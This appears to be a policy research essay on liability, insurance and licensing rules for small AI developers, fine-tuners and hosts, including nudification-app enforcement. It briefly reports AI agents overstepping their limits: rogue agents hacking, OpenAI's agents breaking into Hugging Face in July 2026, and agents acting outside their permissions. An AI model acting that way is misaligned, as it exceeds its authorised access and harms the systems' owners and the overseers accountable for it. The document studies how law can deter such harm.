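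Existing law may not support this policy. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on whether the maker of a model or the company that deploys it should pay. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and "no one could be liable under current law".

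Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants to change that law. On October 7 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue.

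The effect of a rule like this depends on who counts as the "developer". If it is the company that made the underlying model, victims of the firm in the running example could collect from someone with money. If it is the firm that fine-tuned the model, strict liability would apply to a company with $3 million, which would still have no reason to take care. A final bill should name both and make them jointly liable.

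According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and criminal penalties for hacking could apply to either. Stanciuc describes the developers' duty as putting reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That duty would be much easier to enforce, because a company can breach it through simple carelessness, whereas recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk.

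The proposal would do little about small developers under either standard. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that it concerns hacking incidents. It would therefore not cover a faulty update or bad legal advice. If an undercapitalised firm recklessly deployed a well-designed agent, the firm would be the one liable. At a Senate hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

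Two other Senate bills deal with modified models. Under the AI LEAD Act of 2025, a company that deploys someone else's AI system would also be liable if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a bill that would treat such companies as developers. That bill would cover financial harm, which the EU directive mostly leaves out, and would make the original developer and the deployer jointly liable if both contributed to the harm.

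Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have thus settled on similar liability rules for modified models. It seems fair to blame the company that made a safe model dangerous, but that company is often a fine-tuner with little money, so the more responsibility a rule shifts to it, the more of the loss falls on victims. Joint liability helps only if the original developer was also at fault. A legislature that wants to protect victims of a fine-tuner's mistakes has to make a solvent company pay even when that company isn't at fault, and the host running the modified model is the best candidate.

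Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were also considering a general duty of care for AI companies, alongside a federal power to block unsafe models.

### Effects on open models and small customers

Supplier liability could prevent many open releases. If ten careless firms like the one in the running example used an open-weight model, its developer would face $19.4 million a year in expected liability and might receive nothing from them. The developer could avoid this liability only by keeping the weights private. Small firms would then depend on a few companies that could raise their prices, and researchers would lose models they can inspect.

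A national law would also be harder to enforce against some model makers than others. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, where claimants who won in an American or European court would struggle to collect damages. The EU directive deals with foreign manufacturers by making importers liable, but the importer of a Chinese model may be the same small firm that fine-tuned it.

A negligence rule for open releases would do less damage. The developer would be liable if it failed to test the model properly or ignored clear evidence of danger, but not for what strangers did with a carefully tested model. This rule would not address carelessness by the fine-tuner, which is another reason to put residual liability on hosts. Liability comes too late in any case for models that would be dangerous to release however carefully the developer tested them.

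Hosts and model companies may respond to liability by refusing small customers. At Together AI's prices, a start-up that buys 100,000 answers pays the host about $2,000. If checking that start-up cost $5,000, the host would lose money even if the start-up was harmless. Large customers would pass the check easily, but a service like the $10 adviser that helped Joe with an airline claim might not find a supplier.

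Automatic controls would make small customers cheaper to serve. A host could set spending limits on every agent by default, require a person to approve large payments, and reserve detailed checks for customers who want those limits removed. A law could also cover only risky uses, such as agents that can move money or change other companies' systems, and exempt others, such as a cheap AI legal adviser.

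Alternatively, the law could make the supplier liable only if it serves a firm that lacks the required insurance. The supplier would then only have to check a certificate, and the insurer would judge how careful the firm was. This would also help enforce the insurance requirement, because most small firms can't start without a supplier. But the approach depends on insurers selling enough cover and checking their clients properly.

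### Paying twice for the same losses

Many victims are already insured. A person's health insurer pays for treatment after an accident, whoever caused it, and a business may have its own cyber insurance. If a liable company buys insurance for the same losses, the public pays two sets of premiums, one directly and one through higher prices. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for AI companies could therefore leave victims worse off overall, even if it made AI safer than a negligence rule would.

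The objection partly holds in the running example. Even with care, the firm causes $0.5 million of expected harm a year. Shavell cites a rate at which victims receive 42% of what defendants pay, so getting that sum to victims would cost another $0.69 million a year. The careful firm is worth only $0.3 million a year to society, so at that rate it would not be worth keeping open. A single large claim would probably cost less to handle, relative to its size, than the ordinary lawsuits behind Shavell's figure, but the firm would be worth keeping open only if the extra cost stayed below 60% of what victims receive.

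But Geistfeld compares strict liability with negligence, and neither gives a poor firm much reason to take care. A victim's own insurer can't inspect a start-up it has never heard of, so relying on first-party insurance would leave the firm careless and cost society $0.8 million a year. The duplication also shrinks if the victim's insurer can recover its money from the company responsible, as the EU directive allows. The victim's premium should then fall, though the two insurers would still spend money arguing. Geistfeld's point is a good reason to limit supplier liability to large losses that victims are unlikely to have insured in full.

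### Contracts that push the loss back down

Suppliers can try to use contracts to shift the risk back to their customers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that leading developers already do this to start-ups that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The institute has drafted model legislation that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

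A common method is an indemnity, a promise by the customer to repay the supplier for any damages. If the customer is a large bank, an indemnity can shift the whole loss back to the bank, which may be sensible if the bank caused the problem. But an indemnity from the firm in the running example is worth at most $3 million, so the supplier still bears $97 million and has just as much reason to check the firm. A law doesn't need to ban indemnities, because they do little to weaken residual liability in the cases where it matters most.

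An indemnity could even help if the supplier required security for it. A host might require a risky customer to buy $24 million of insurance naming the host as a beneficiary. The customer would then face much the same incentives as under a legal insurance requirement, but the government would not have to set the amount.

A disclaimer does more harm because it takes away the customer's claim. The EU directive voids such terms for anyone it entitles to compensation. A legislature should also protect other customers' right to sue the supplier when the small firm can't pay, especially customers who can't judge the risk.

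Usage policies are a less obvious way to shift the loss. A supplier can forbid dangerous uses in its terms, do nothing to enforce them, and still cite the ban as evidence of reasonable care under negligence. Under residual liability, the ban helps the supplier only if it prevents harm, so the supplier has a reason to look for violations.

Hyperdimensional would rely much more on contracts. In its proposal, AI systems would negotiate the terms for each customer, so a florist might get generous protection from the AI company and a hospital much less. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and participating AI companies would be shielded from other lawsuits. The scheme isn't meant for catastrophes.

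One reader replied that the main dispute concerns injured strangers, who have no contract with either company. The proposal allows for terms that compensate them, but the companies have little reason to offer generous ones. In the running example, if third parties suffered the $100 million harm and the supplier were shielded from liability, the firm and its supplier would together lose only $3 million, so they would save money by leaving the victims out of their contract. Contracts can divide a loss well between companies that both have to bear it, so the law must first give victims a claim against the supplier.

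A supplier could also sell access through a subsidiary with few assets, and victims would then need a way to recover damages from the parent company.

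## Reaching owners and lenders, and stopping firms from escaping liability

The more a company has to pay for harm, the more reason its owners have to keep their money out of it. The table lists six ways they can do this, in the order a designer should check them. Those at the top are cheap, usually legal, and let the business carry on much as before, while those at the bottom lose the firm more customers but are much harder to stop.

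| Escape route | What happens | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Thin subsidiary | The risky work moves to a company with few assets | Parent company pays the shortfall |
| Paying out assets | Owners take the money before victims claim | Power to recover the payments |
| Sale to a weaker firm | The buyer can't pay for the harm | Proof of insurance or a bond at the sale |
| Dissolution | The company closes before the harm comes to light | Insurance for late claims, paid for in advance |
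| Moving abroad | Courts can't reach the firm or its money | Action against hosts, app stores and other suppliers |
| Anonymous release | Nobody knows whom to sue | Identity checks by platforms that distribute models |

Compulsory insurance blocks the first four routes if it applies to whichever company operates the system and covers late claims, because the insurer then pays victims regardless of what the owners do with their money. The other defences matter most where insurers won't sell enough cover.

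### Thin subsidiaries

A subsidiary is a company that another company, its parent, owns or controls. Limited liability protects the parent just as it protects any other shareholder. If a company with $50 million of assets operated the business in the running example itself, it would have enough at stake to take care, and it would keep $0.55 million a year after paying for care and its own expected losses. If it moved the business to a subsidiary with $3 million, the subsidiary could skip the care and keep $1.14 million. The move would require only some paperwork, and the owners would gain $0.59 million a year while society would lose $1.1 million.

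In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) measured how parent companies respond to this kind of protection. Under the US Superfund law, companies responsible for toxic sites must pay to clean them up, which costs $43 million a site on average. Some federal appeals courts used to make parents pay for insolvent subsidiaries that they controlled or could have controlled. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had operated the polluting plant itself.

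The ruling changed the law in some parts of the country but not in others, where courts had already taken the narrower view. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas, using data on 6,953 parent companies and adjusting for differences between parents and between chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others. They also cut back on pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes by 15–17%. Production and employment hardly changed, so the plants polluted more because they took less care.

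The increase in pollution after the ruling came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay. The increase was larger where the parent was close to financial distress or where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. Many AI start-ups have both features, since they lose money and pay their staff partly in share options. The overall increase was modest, but the ruling only narrowed an already limited liability, so removing that liability altogether might have had a larger effect.

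The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, with each extra layer of companies in a corporate group associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence of causation, because companies with dirtier plants may choose to add more layers.

A company can also hand dangerous work to outsiders. Hazards such as workplace chemicals may cause disease decades after exposure, so large firms have a strong incentive to pass the work to small ones, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. Using data on the American economy from 1967 to 1980, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found that small firms had entered industries with these hazards unusually fast, and linked this to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

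Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, cite this as evidence that many small firms existed mainly to avoid liability, but acknowledge that the study does not report how many of the firms were subsidiaries rather than independent. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compared state laws on hazardous waste, casts some doubt on the finding. Under strict liability, it found, small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Strict liability still reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases overall. A designer of liability rules should therefore expect some dangerous work to move to small firms, but not enough to make liability useless.

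American courts can disregard a company's separate legal status and make its owners pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They seldom do so merely because the company had too little money. Victims usually also have to show that the owners misused the company, for example by mixing its money with their own. Millon argues in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* that limited liability should not let shareholders behave opportunistically towards third parties. A parent company that put a dangerous model in a subsidiary with almost no assets would be a good candidate for veil piercing.

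But the parent has to predict what a court will do. The $50 million company above would take care only if it saw at least a 50% chance that a court would make it pay. A statute that made parents liable for whatever their subsidiaries couldn't pay would be more reliable and would give up little of value. As Akey and Appel note, limited liability saves ordinary shareholders the trouble of monitoring a company, but a parent is well placed to do that anyway.

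### Taking the money out

The owners of the firm in the running example could pay themselves most of its $3 million as a dividend. If the firm later went bankrupt in the US, the trustee could try to recover the money, but would have to show that the owners meant to cheat creditors, or that the payment left the firm insolvent or with too little capital. The trustee can usually challenge dividends paid up to two years before the bankruptcy under federal law, and up to about four years before under most state laws, compared with 90 days for ordinary payments to creditors.

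Whether the firm was insolvent depends on how a court values liability for a disaster that hasn't happened. Courts often multiply a possible debt by its probability. At a 2% risk, the $100 million liability would count as $2 million, so a $2.5 million dividend would make the firm insolvent. A $0.9 million dividend would pass this test, although it would reduce what victims could collect by almost a third. A regulator can avoid this dispute by requiring firms to get permission for any dividend that would leave them with less than a set sum.

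Loans can achieve the same result before the firm opens. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that an owner can lend money to a company instead of buying shares in it. If the founders lend the firm its $3 million and take security over everything it owns, they rank ahead of the victims in bankruptcy, and the victims may get nothing. American courts can sometimes rank an owner's loan behind other debts, usually when the owner has behaved unfairly. A law that requires a firm to hold assets should therefore deduct secured debts, including those to its owners, from the assets it counts.

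### Selling or closing the business

The $50 million company could also sell the risky business instead of moving it to a subsidiary. The business is worth $0.55 million a year to the company but $1.14 million a year to a careless buyer with $3 million of assets. The buyer can pay more even if it runs the business no better, because it would escape most of the liability.

In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) looked for this pattern by tracking hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. About 8% of the wells changed operators in a typical year, excluding internal reorganisations and large corporate mergers. A well at the 25th percentile of expected revenue was about two percentage points more likely to change hands in a year than one at the 75th. Outside the most valuable quarter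 of wells, the buyer was on average smaller than the seller.

Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. According to NBER's summary, wells that a large firm had sold to a small one were about nine points less likely to be plugged than wells that stayed with a large firm, and wells that one small firm had sold to another were about 13 points less likely.

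Some of these sales may have happened because small operators can run old wells more cheaply. Wells sold to them were more likely to keep producing, though total output hardly changed. Armitage told Resources for the Future that the study adjusted for each well's age, depth, output and likely plugging cost, but could not perfectly isolate the effect of the sale. Lower running costs and the chance to avoid plugging costs probably both motivate sales, but skill at production does not easily explain why wells that no longer produce anything were plugged less often after such sales.

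Armitage discussed a proposal, which several states are considering, to require a larger bond when a well changes hands. This would fill a gap in rules like the Texas bond law, which sets bond amounts by well depth or the number of wells. Bonds cost small buyers more, and Armitage thinks the extra cost is justified if it reflects a higher risk of bankruptcy. But if sureties charge more only because they know little about small firms, the rule would also block some useful sales.

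The regulator could refuse to let a firm transfer a risky AI service until the buyer showed that it had the same insurance or assets as the seller. The law could also keep the seller liable for several years for any damages the buyer couldn't pay, which would give the seller a reason to choose a careful buyer. The US government already does something similar with offshore oil leases, where it can make earlier owners pay to remove old wells and platforms if the current owner can't.

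Claims against the buyer help when a weak firm sells to a richer one. A company that buys only another's assets usually doesn't take on its debts unless, for example, the buyer is really the old company under a new name. Hansmann and Kraakman describe a further rule in some states that makes a buyer that continues the seller's product line liable for earlier harm from defective products.

An AI start-up can avoid this rule by breaking itself up. A buyer that takes over the whole service, with its name and customers, might be liable for past faults. But if one company hires the engineers and another buys the code, there may be no successor to sue. The valuable parts of such a business can separate easily. Robin AI's team and former employees, for example, went to two different companies, although there is no sign that anyone arranged this to avoid claims.

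A firm can also dissolve while solvent and distribute its money to its owners. State laws let victims recover that money for a limited time, which Hansmann and Kraakman put at three to five years, and each shareholder owes no more than they received. That period may be too short for some AI harms. A legislature could extend it, but it would be simpler to make the firm buy insurance for late claims before it closes.

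### Making shareholders pay

All these defences leave limited liability in place for ordinary shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman would remove it for harm to people who never agreed to deal with the company on those terms, while keeping it for claims by lenders and other contractual creditors. If damages exceeded the company's assets, a shareholder who owned 1% of the company would owe 1% of the shortfall, even if other shareholders could not pay their part.

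Suppose a founder with $2 million of savings owns 60% of the firm in the running example, a well-funded venture capital fund owns 30%, and employees own the rest. A disaster would leave $97 million unpaid, of which the founder would owe $58.2 million and the fund $29.1 million. The founder could pay only $2 million, so taking care would reduce the founder's expected losses by about $57,000 a year, far less than the founder's $240,000 share of the cost of care.

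The fund has much more to lose. Care would save it $450,000 a year, more than the $400,000 cost, so it would make care a condition of its investment or even pay the whole cost itself. The proposal works here because one shareholder has both money and some influence over the firm. It would have little effect on a start-up owned entirely by its founders because, as Hansmann and Kraakman accept, personal bankruptcy still limits what a shareholder can lose.

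Critics have focused on how victims would collect. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that proportionate liability could require thousands of lawsuits, and proposes instead to hold liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act. Victims could usually enforce this in one case. That is a good argument against proportionate liability for large public companies, but a start-up may have only a dozen shareholders. LoPucki's rule would also reach the wrong person in the example, because the founder controls the firm while the fund has the money. It would work much better against a parent company, which usually has both control and money.

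Investors would also look for ways around the rule. The law professor Joseph Grundfest argued that shares would end up with people whom courts couldn't reach. A venture fund could hold each investment through a separate shell company, or give a start-up a loan that the fund could later convert into shares. The law would have to treat the fund as a shareholder in both cases.

The Regulatory Review's *Passing Liability to States of Incorporation* (2025) describes an alternative from the legal scholar Verstein, in which the state where a company was incorporated would pay any damages the company couldn't. Victims would have a single solvent defendant, and each state would have a reason to demand more from the companies it registered, perhaps by making their shareholders contribute. But a state that charged every company the same fee would give none of them a reason to take care, and the plan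 would do nothing about companies registered abroad.

### Making lenders pay

Lenders have money and already examine a firm's finances before making a loan. Under American environmental law, a lender could sometimes be liable for a borrower's pollution, as Burcat, Shorey and colleagues (1991) explained when the rules were still in dispute. Congress narrowed this liability in 1996, so lenders are generally not liable if they take no part in managing the borrower's business.

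Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making lenders fully liable can cause more accidents. A liable lender raises its interest rate to cover possible damages. The borrower pays the extra interest only if there is no accident, because an accident bankrupts it. The borrower therefore gains less by avoiding an accident. If the lender can't see how careful the borrower is, and so can't reward care with a lower rate, the borrower takes less care.

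This result holds only if the borrower was careful to begin with, so it does not apply to the firm in the running example. The table instead uses a firm with the same risks and cost of care, but with $27 million of its own to lose and a gain of $2.5 million a year. It shows what happens if the firm's lender becomes liable for the other $73 million and can't observe how careful the firm is. The figures exclude ordinary interest on the loan.

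| Per year | Lender not liable | Lender fully liable |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm take care? | Yes | No |
| Extra interest if there is no disaster | $0 | $1.49 million |
| Chance of disaster | 0.5% | 2% |
| Firm's result | +$1.965 million | +$0.5 million |
| Society's result | +$1.6 million | +$0.5 million |

Without lender liability, taking care costs the firm $400,000 a year and saves it $405,000, so it takes care. With lender liability, the firm pays more interest, which reduces what it has to lose to about $25.5 million. Care then saves it only $383,000 a year, so it stops taking care. The chance of disaster quadruples, although the victims would now collect in full.

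Pitchford found that partial lender liability works better. If the law capped the lender's share at $15 million, the extra interest would be too small to change the firm's decision, and victims could collect $42 million instead of $27 million. A minimum equity requirement, which makes owners put in more of their own money, can be equally efficient, but victims may receive less from the lender. Replying to critics under the same title, Pitchford (2001) accepted that the harmful effect is weaker when firms have more money or lenders have more bargaining power.

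When disasters are rare, few firms are close enough to the threshold for the extra interest to matter. A firm with $30 million to lose would stay careful even if its lender were fully liable. For the firm in the running example, a fully liable lender would have much the same effect as an insurer under a $100 million requirement.

The larger problem with lender liability for small AI developers is that few depend on bank loans. Most of their money comes from shareholders, and a firm that rents its computing power has little to offer as security. Lender liability is mainly useful for stopping investors from calling their shares loans to escape liability.

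### Nudification apps and operators nobody can find

Operators of "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, have used the last two routes on the list. The victims are third parties and the operators are clearly at fault, but it is hard to find them and make them pay.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 AI nudifier websites. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported the results after 18 months. Chiu's office had formally delivered the lawsuit to eight defendants and was still trying to reach one more. Two of the eight had settled, and the office expected to win by default against at least three others. Eleven of the sites had shut down, at least in California.

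That has worked fairly well for closing sites, but it brings victims little money. A default judgment means the defendant never answered, and someone still has to find assets to seize. Chiu also said that victims can almost never work out which website produced an image, so most could not name the right defendant.

ClothOff, a well-known app for making fake nudes, illustrates how operators hide. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that a loose network of companies was behind the app and related sites, and that the photograph of a supposed chief executive was AI-generated. In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued over a fake nude that a classmate had allegedly made with the app. Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* reports that the complaint names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two people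 in Belarus. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* reports that finding the defendants was already difficult. Both major app stores and most social platforms had banned ClothOff, but people could still use it on the web and through Telegram.

Suing a defendant abroad can be slow even when its address is known. *Second Circuit Rejects Email Service on Chinese Defendants* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes an American appeals court's ruling that a company couldn't serve a lawsuit on defendants in China by email and had to send the papers through China's Ministry of Justice. The case was about counterfeit goods, but someone suing a small Chinese AI developer would face the same obstacle.

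When victims can't find the operator, they may sue someone else. In Pennsylvania, families sued a private school and several AI companies they could not name over sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. Women who sued over images made by the chatbot Grok could readily identify its operator, xAI, because it is a large American company.

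Authorities can still stop some operators without collecting any money. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web addresses of sites that published deepfake nudes. The Ukrainian developer of OnlyFake, a site that used AI to fake identity documents, spent a year in jail in the US, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. But seized sites can reopen at new addresses, and authorities can't imprison operators they can't arrest.

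### What the EU ban can reach

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems for nudification and for generating child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026. A company may not put a system on the market if it is intended for either purpose. The ban also covers other systems if people could foreseeably and repeatedly use them in these ways and the company has not taken reasonable safety measures, such as filtering outputs or acting on reports of misuse. Using any system for either purpose is also illegal, though generating such an image by accident is not.

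The rule on safety measures matters most for ordinary small developers. A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight image model and sells access to it can break the law without meaning to by leaving out the filters. Such a firm usually has a name, an address and customers it wants to keep, so the threat of a fine or an order to withdraw the product can deter it.

The ban is weaker against modified open-weight models. The original developer must guard against foreseeable ways around its safety measures, but only those that don't need "significant technical modification". If someone else retrains the model to remove the protections and publishes it, that person is responsible, but can't be fined if they are anonymous. Under the regulation, what corrections are reasonable also depends on how a developer released the model, for example as open source.

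The ban is part of the AI Act, so small operators face the Act's lower cap on fines, not the €35 million cited in news reports. Victims have to rely on national law for compensation.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. One afternoon is far too short to test enforcement, and the European Commission is consulting on guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). But the only site that seemed to have closed was subject to Estonian law, which suggests that the ban may work better against firms within easy reach of a European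 court.

The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools. Pressure on such companies is probably the best way to limit operators abroad, because even an anonymous app needs hosting, advertising and a way to take payments. ClothOff survived after the app stores removed it, which suggests that such pressure will reduce the number of users without closing every site.

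Most small AI developers would find it much harder to disappear. The firm in the running example would keep $0.665 million a year if it complied with a $27 million insurance requirement. If it moved somewhere that no court could reach, it could keep its $1.2 million gain, minus whatever it had earned from customers who left. Moving would be worthwhile only if it cost the firm less than about 45% of that gain. A company that sells agents to banks would probably lose nearly all its customers, while an app whose users want to stay anonymous might lose very few.

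## Licensing developers and checking them before harm occurs

A regulator can also require safeguards and check for them while a firm is still trading. A licence is the strongest form of this, because the firm needs permission to operate and the regulator can withdraw it. Rules enforced before harm occurs work on judgment-proof firms because the penalty only has to exceed the cost of the safeguards, rather than match the harm.

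### How many firms to inspect

Suppose the law requires the firm in the running example to take its usual precautions, which cost $0.4 million a year, and fines it all of its $3 million if an inspector finds them missing. If the regulator inspects a share r of firms each year, a firm that skips the precautions expects to lose r × $3 million. It complies if that loss is at least $0.4 million, so r must be at least 0.4/3, or 13.3%, which is one visit every seven and a half years. Taking the precautions also saves the firm $45,000 a year in expected damages, which would lower the minimum r to 11.8%.

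The same $3 million did almost nothing to deter carelessness when the firm could lose it only after a disaster, because taking care reduced the chance of that by just 1.5 percentage points a year. With inspections, taking care removes a 13.3% annual chance of losing the money. If each inspection cost $50,000, the programme would cost about $6,700 per firm a year, compared with a possible gain to society of $1.1 million.

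A valuable licence reduces the number of inspections needed. The firm makes $0.8 million a year after paying for care. If its owners value the right to continue operating at ten times that, they have $8 million to lose on top of the fine, and the regulator needs to inspect only 3.6% of firms. If there were no fine, the threat of losing the licence would be enough if the regulator inspected 5%. Revoking a licence, unlike fining the firm, doesn't take money that victims might later need.

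The threat is weaker for a firm that expects to close anyway. If such a start-up has $600,000 left, the regulator would have to inspect 67% of firms like it each year to deter them. Below $400,000, even inspecting every firm yearly would not be enough. A regulator should therefore ask for accounts and inspect firms most often when they are running out of money. A low legal cap on fines also weakens the threat. The AI Act limits the fine to €150,000 for a firm with €5 million of turnover, and deterring each firm at that level would take more than two inspections a year.

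Inspections also work for precautions that limit the size of an accident. Liability gives a poor firm no reason to pay $0.1 million a year for the emergency shut-off, but inspecting 3.3% of firms, with a $3 million fine for those without one, would be enough to give it a reason.

A safety rule is less effective against firms that shouldn't operate at all. The firm with the same risks that gains only $0.5 million a year would still keep $85,000 after paying for care and its own expected losses. It would therefore comply and stay open, although it would cost society $0.4 million a year. To close it, the licence would also have to require insurance or charge a fee for the remaining harm.

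### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Most small developers could not pay for all the harm they might do, which is a reason to regulate them. That reason is very strong for a firm that can cover only 3% of the harm. Another reason is that victims will often not sue. Someone who loses a court case because of bad AI advice, for example, may never learn that the advice was bad. This second reason is weaker for firms that sell to companies, because business clients who find their files published would know whom to sue.

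Liability costs less to run than inspections because courts examine a firm only after harm has occurred, while inspectors also have to visit firms that will never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, concludes that courts should therefore usually examine a firm's behaviour in more detail than regulators do. In the running example, about one careful firm in 200 would cause a disaster each year, while the regulator would have to inspect more than one in eight. Inspectors are better suited to checking a few simple facts than to judging everything a firm did.

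Another reason to prefer liability is that developers usually know more about their risks than regulators do. A developer knows which clients rely on it and what its agents can access, while a regulator may know neither. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that a regulator who can't tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a firm with the average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little.

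The main reason not to license every small developer is that low-risk firms would have to take care that costs more than the harm it prevents. This loss can be large. Suppose some firms have the risks in the running example and others have a tenth of those risks. Requiring care gains society $1.1 million a year for each dangerous firm but loses $0.25 million for each low-risk firm, so a rule that covered both would be worthwhile only if at least 19% of the firms were dangerous.

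Regulators sometimes know more about a risk than firms do. In an extension of the 1983 model, part of the risk is common to all firms and only the regulator can observe it. Regulation then has an advantage when firms underestimate that risk. For example, a government laboratory might find that a popular open-weight model loses its safeguards after ordinary fine-tuning, which a start-up with six employees would probably miss. A rule also works on the overconfident founders described earlier, because they can see that an inspector might come even if they think a disaster is very unlikely.

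Shavell recommends using both regulation and liability in most cases. The regulator can set a fairly low standard that even the safest firms should meet, and the threat of damages leads riskier firms to do more. In Shavell's numerical example, firms could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard under regulation alone would make each firm spend $86.12 on care.

| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Better system if used alone | Best standard if used together |
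|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing. The firms in that row can still pay for at least 60% of the harm they might do. The firm in the running example can pay for a far smaller share, so only the standard can make it take adequate precautions.

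If a licence requires insurance, the firm pays for its remaining risk through its premium. Liability still matters for richer firms under the same rule. Protecting licensed firms from lawsuits would therefore be a mistake, and Shavell notes that complying with safety rules does not normally protect a firm from them.

### The parts of a licence

To determine who needs a licence, American laws mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a company can calculate it in advance. This misses firms that adapt existing models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The $31.50 fine-tuning job described earlier, with 27 billion parameters and 30 million tokens in all, would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold in California's law is 10²⁶, about 20 million times as many.

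A licence requirement based on what a model can do matches the risk more closely. It might apply to any model that can turn published security fixes into working attacks. But someone has to run the tests, and fine-tuning or better tools can change the result. It would be cheaper to test each popular open-weight model once and then require a licence for certain uses of any model that met the capability threshold, including modified versions.

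For small firms, a licensing trigger based on use is probably best, because a firm already knows whether it applies. The law could draw the line suggested for supplier liability and license only risky uses, such as agents that can move money. It could also exempt firms with very few clients. If each client could lose $3 million and the other figures in the running example stayed the same, care would be worth its cost only for a firm with at least nine clients. Publishing a model's weights needs a separate trigger, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

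The tests should cover the version the firm sells, not just the original model. A short list would suit a small firm: try each update on old cases, send it to a few clients first, limit what agents can spend, and show that the shut-off works. An inspector can check all of these in a day or two.

A licensing scheme can easily require proof of insurance or a bond. The regulator would refuse to issue a licence without a certificate, and would suspend the licence when the insurer reported that the policy had ended. This would also identify uninsured firms, at least among those that apply.

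Incident reports help the regulator improve the other rules. Schwarcz and Wolff argue for starting with reporting because regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing which safeguards to require, and records of what went wrong would help both. They point out that the US could have required companies to report cyber incidents 20 years earlier than it did.

The definition of an incident has to be specific. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California already required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says it is unclear whether the break-in qualified. For a small developer, the law could list the events that count, such as an agent acting outside its permissions or one error affecting more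 than 20 clients.

The largest companies already disagree about how often they should be inspected. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, compares Illinois's yearly audits, which mainly check whether labs follow their own safety guidelines, with a Massachusetts Senate proposal for outside reviews of the models' dangers at least every 120 days. An OpenAI official likened the Illinois audits to a car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart. OpenAI warned that the reviews would delay models that could improve computer security, while Anthropic supported the proposal. A start-up needs the quicker kind of check, but unannounced, and the regulator should be able to see at any time which version of its model is running.

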